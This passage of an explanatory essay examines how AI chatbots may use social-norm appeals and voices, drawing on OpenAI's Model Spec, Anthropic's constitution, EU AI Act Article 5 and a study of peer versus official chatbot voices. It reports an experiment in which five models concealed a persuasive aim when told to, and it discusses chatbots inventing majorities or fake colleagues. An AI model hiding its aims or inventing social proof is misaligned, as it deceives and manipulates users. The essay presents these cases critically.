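OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that invents a percentage for a norm appeal breaks the honesty requirement, and making up a majority is hard to reconcile with supporting agency.

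The update also includes a default that the model should follow relevant social norms. This default covers the model's own behaviour, such as respecting professional customs, and does not permit it to use norms to influence users.

OpenAI also addresses steering people for their own good. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may suggest that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could mention what colleagues do as something to consider, but should not select facts to lead the user to the choice the model thinks best.

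Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's red lines, which no instruction can override, have not changed. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It is unclear whether promoting a random book to millions of shoppers would break this promise.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The book experiment, run in January and February 2026, also gives reason for caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were among the five models that concealed their aim when told to, and the researchers found no significant differences between models.

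Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. Its standard for manipulation is close to the test of noticing. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and Anthropic treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Companies that build on Claude may give it a persona, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A persona like Radhika would therefore be allowed, but Claude should not claim that she is a real colleague.

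Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

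An invented claim about "76% of customers" on a shipping page would almost certainly fall outside Article 5 because the harm is too small, though consumer law on misleading claims could apply. Article 5 would be much more likely to cover a health chatbot that invented a majority to discourage treatment. It applies to a technique's effect as well as its objective, so a company could not avoid the ban just by showing that it had not meant to distort anyone's decision.

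### Switching voices by situation

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that a chatbot switch from a peer's voice to an official one when the stakes rise. The chatbot would have to detect this from signals such as several focused questions on one subject, the severity of the problem and its own confidence in the answer.

The proposal does fairly well on the test of noticing. Most users would probably accept an explanation such as "We use the official voice for doses because people check it more carefully." The test of truth is harder, because an official voice is honest only if the guideline exists and contains the advice, and a peer's story is honest only if a colleague really told it. If both conditions hold, switching between the voices changes which real source the chatbot cites, but if neither does, it only replaces one false source with another. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves warn against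 imitating a peer's legitimacy without safeguards.

Their signals can also conflict. They suggest firm wording such as "you must" when the answer is certain and softer wording when it is contested. If a worker asks about a dangerous dose and the chatbot is unsure of the answer, the danger calls for the official voice but the uncertainty calls for hesitation. It is safer to show the guideline itself, admit the uncertainty and refer the worker to a supervisor. This fits their separate advice that a chatbot should reveal low confidence and the basis for its answers.

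Mistakes in switching could be costly. In the Rajasthan study, workers followed about 8% of wrong answers in the official voice and 94% in the peer's. If a chatbot recognised 90% of dangerous questions and used the peer's voice for the rest, workers would follow

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 94% ≈ 17%

of its wrong answers to dangerous questions, twice as many as if it had used the official voice throughout. The official voice is therefore the better default, with the peer's voice only for questions that are clearly harmless.

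Repeated use could change these rates. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the official voice might become routine and stop making people pause, or might gain authority over time. Switching between voices could help by keeping the official one rare, but it could also teach workers that a friendly voice means low stakes, making them less careful whenever the chatbot failed to switch.
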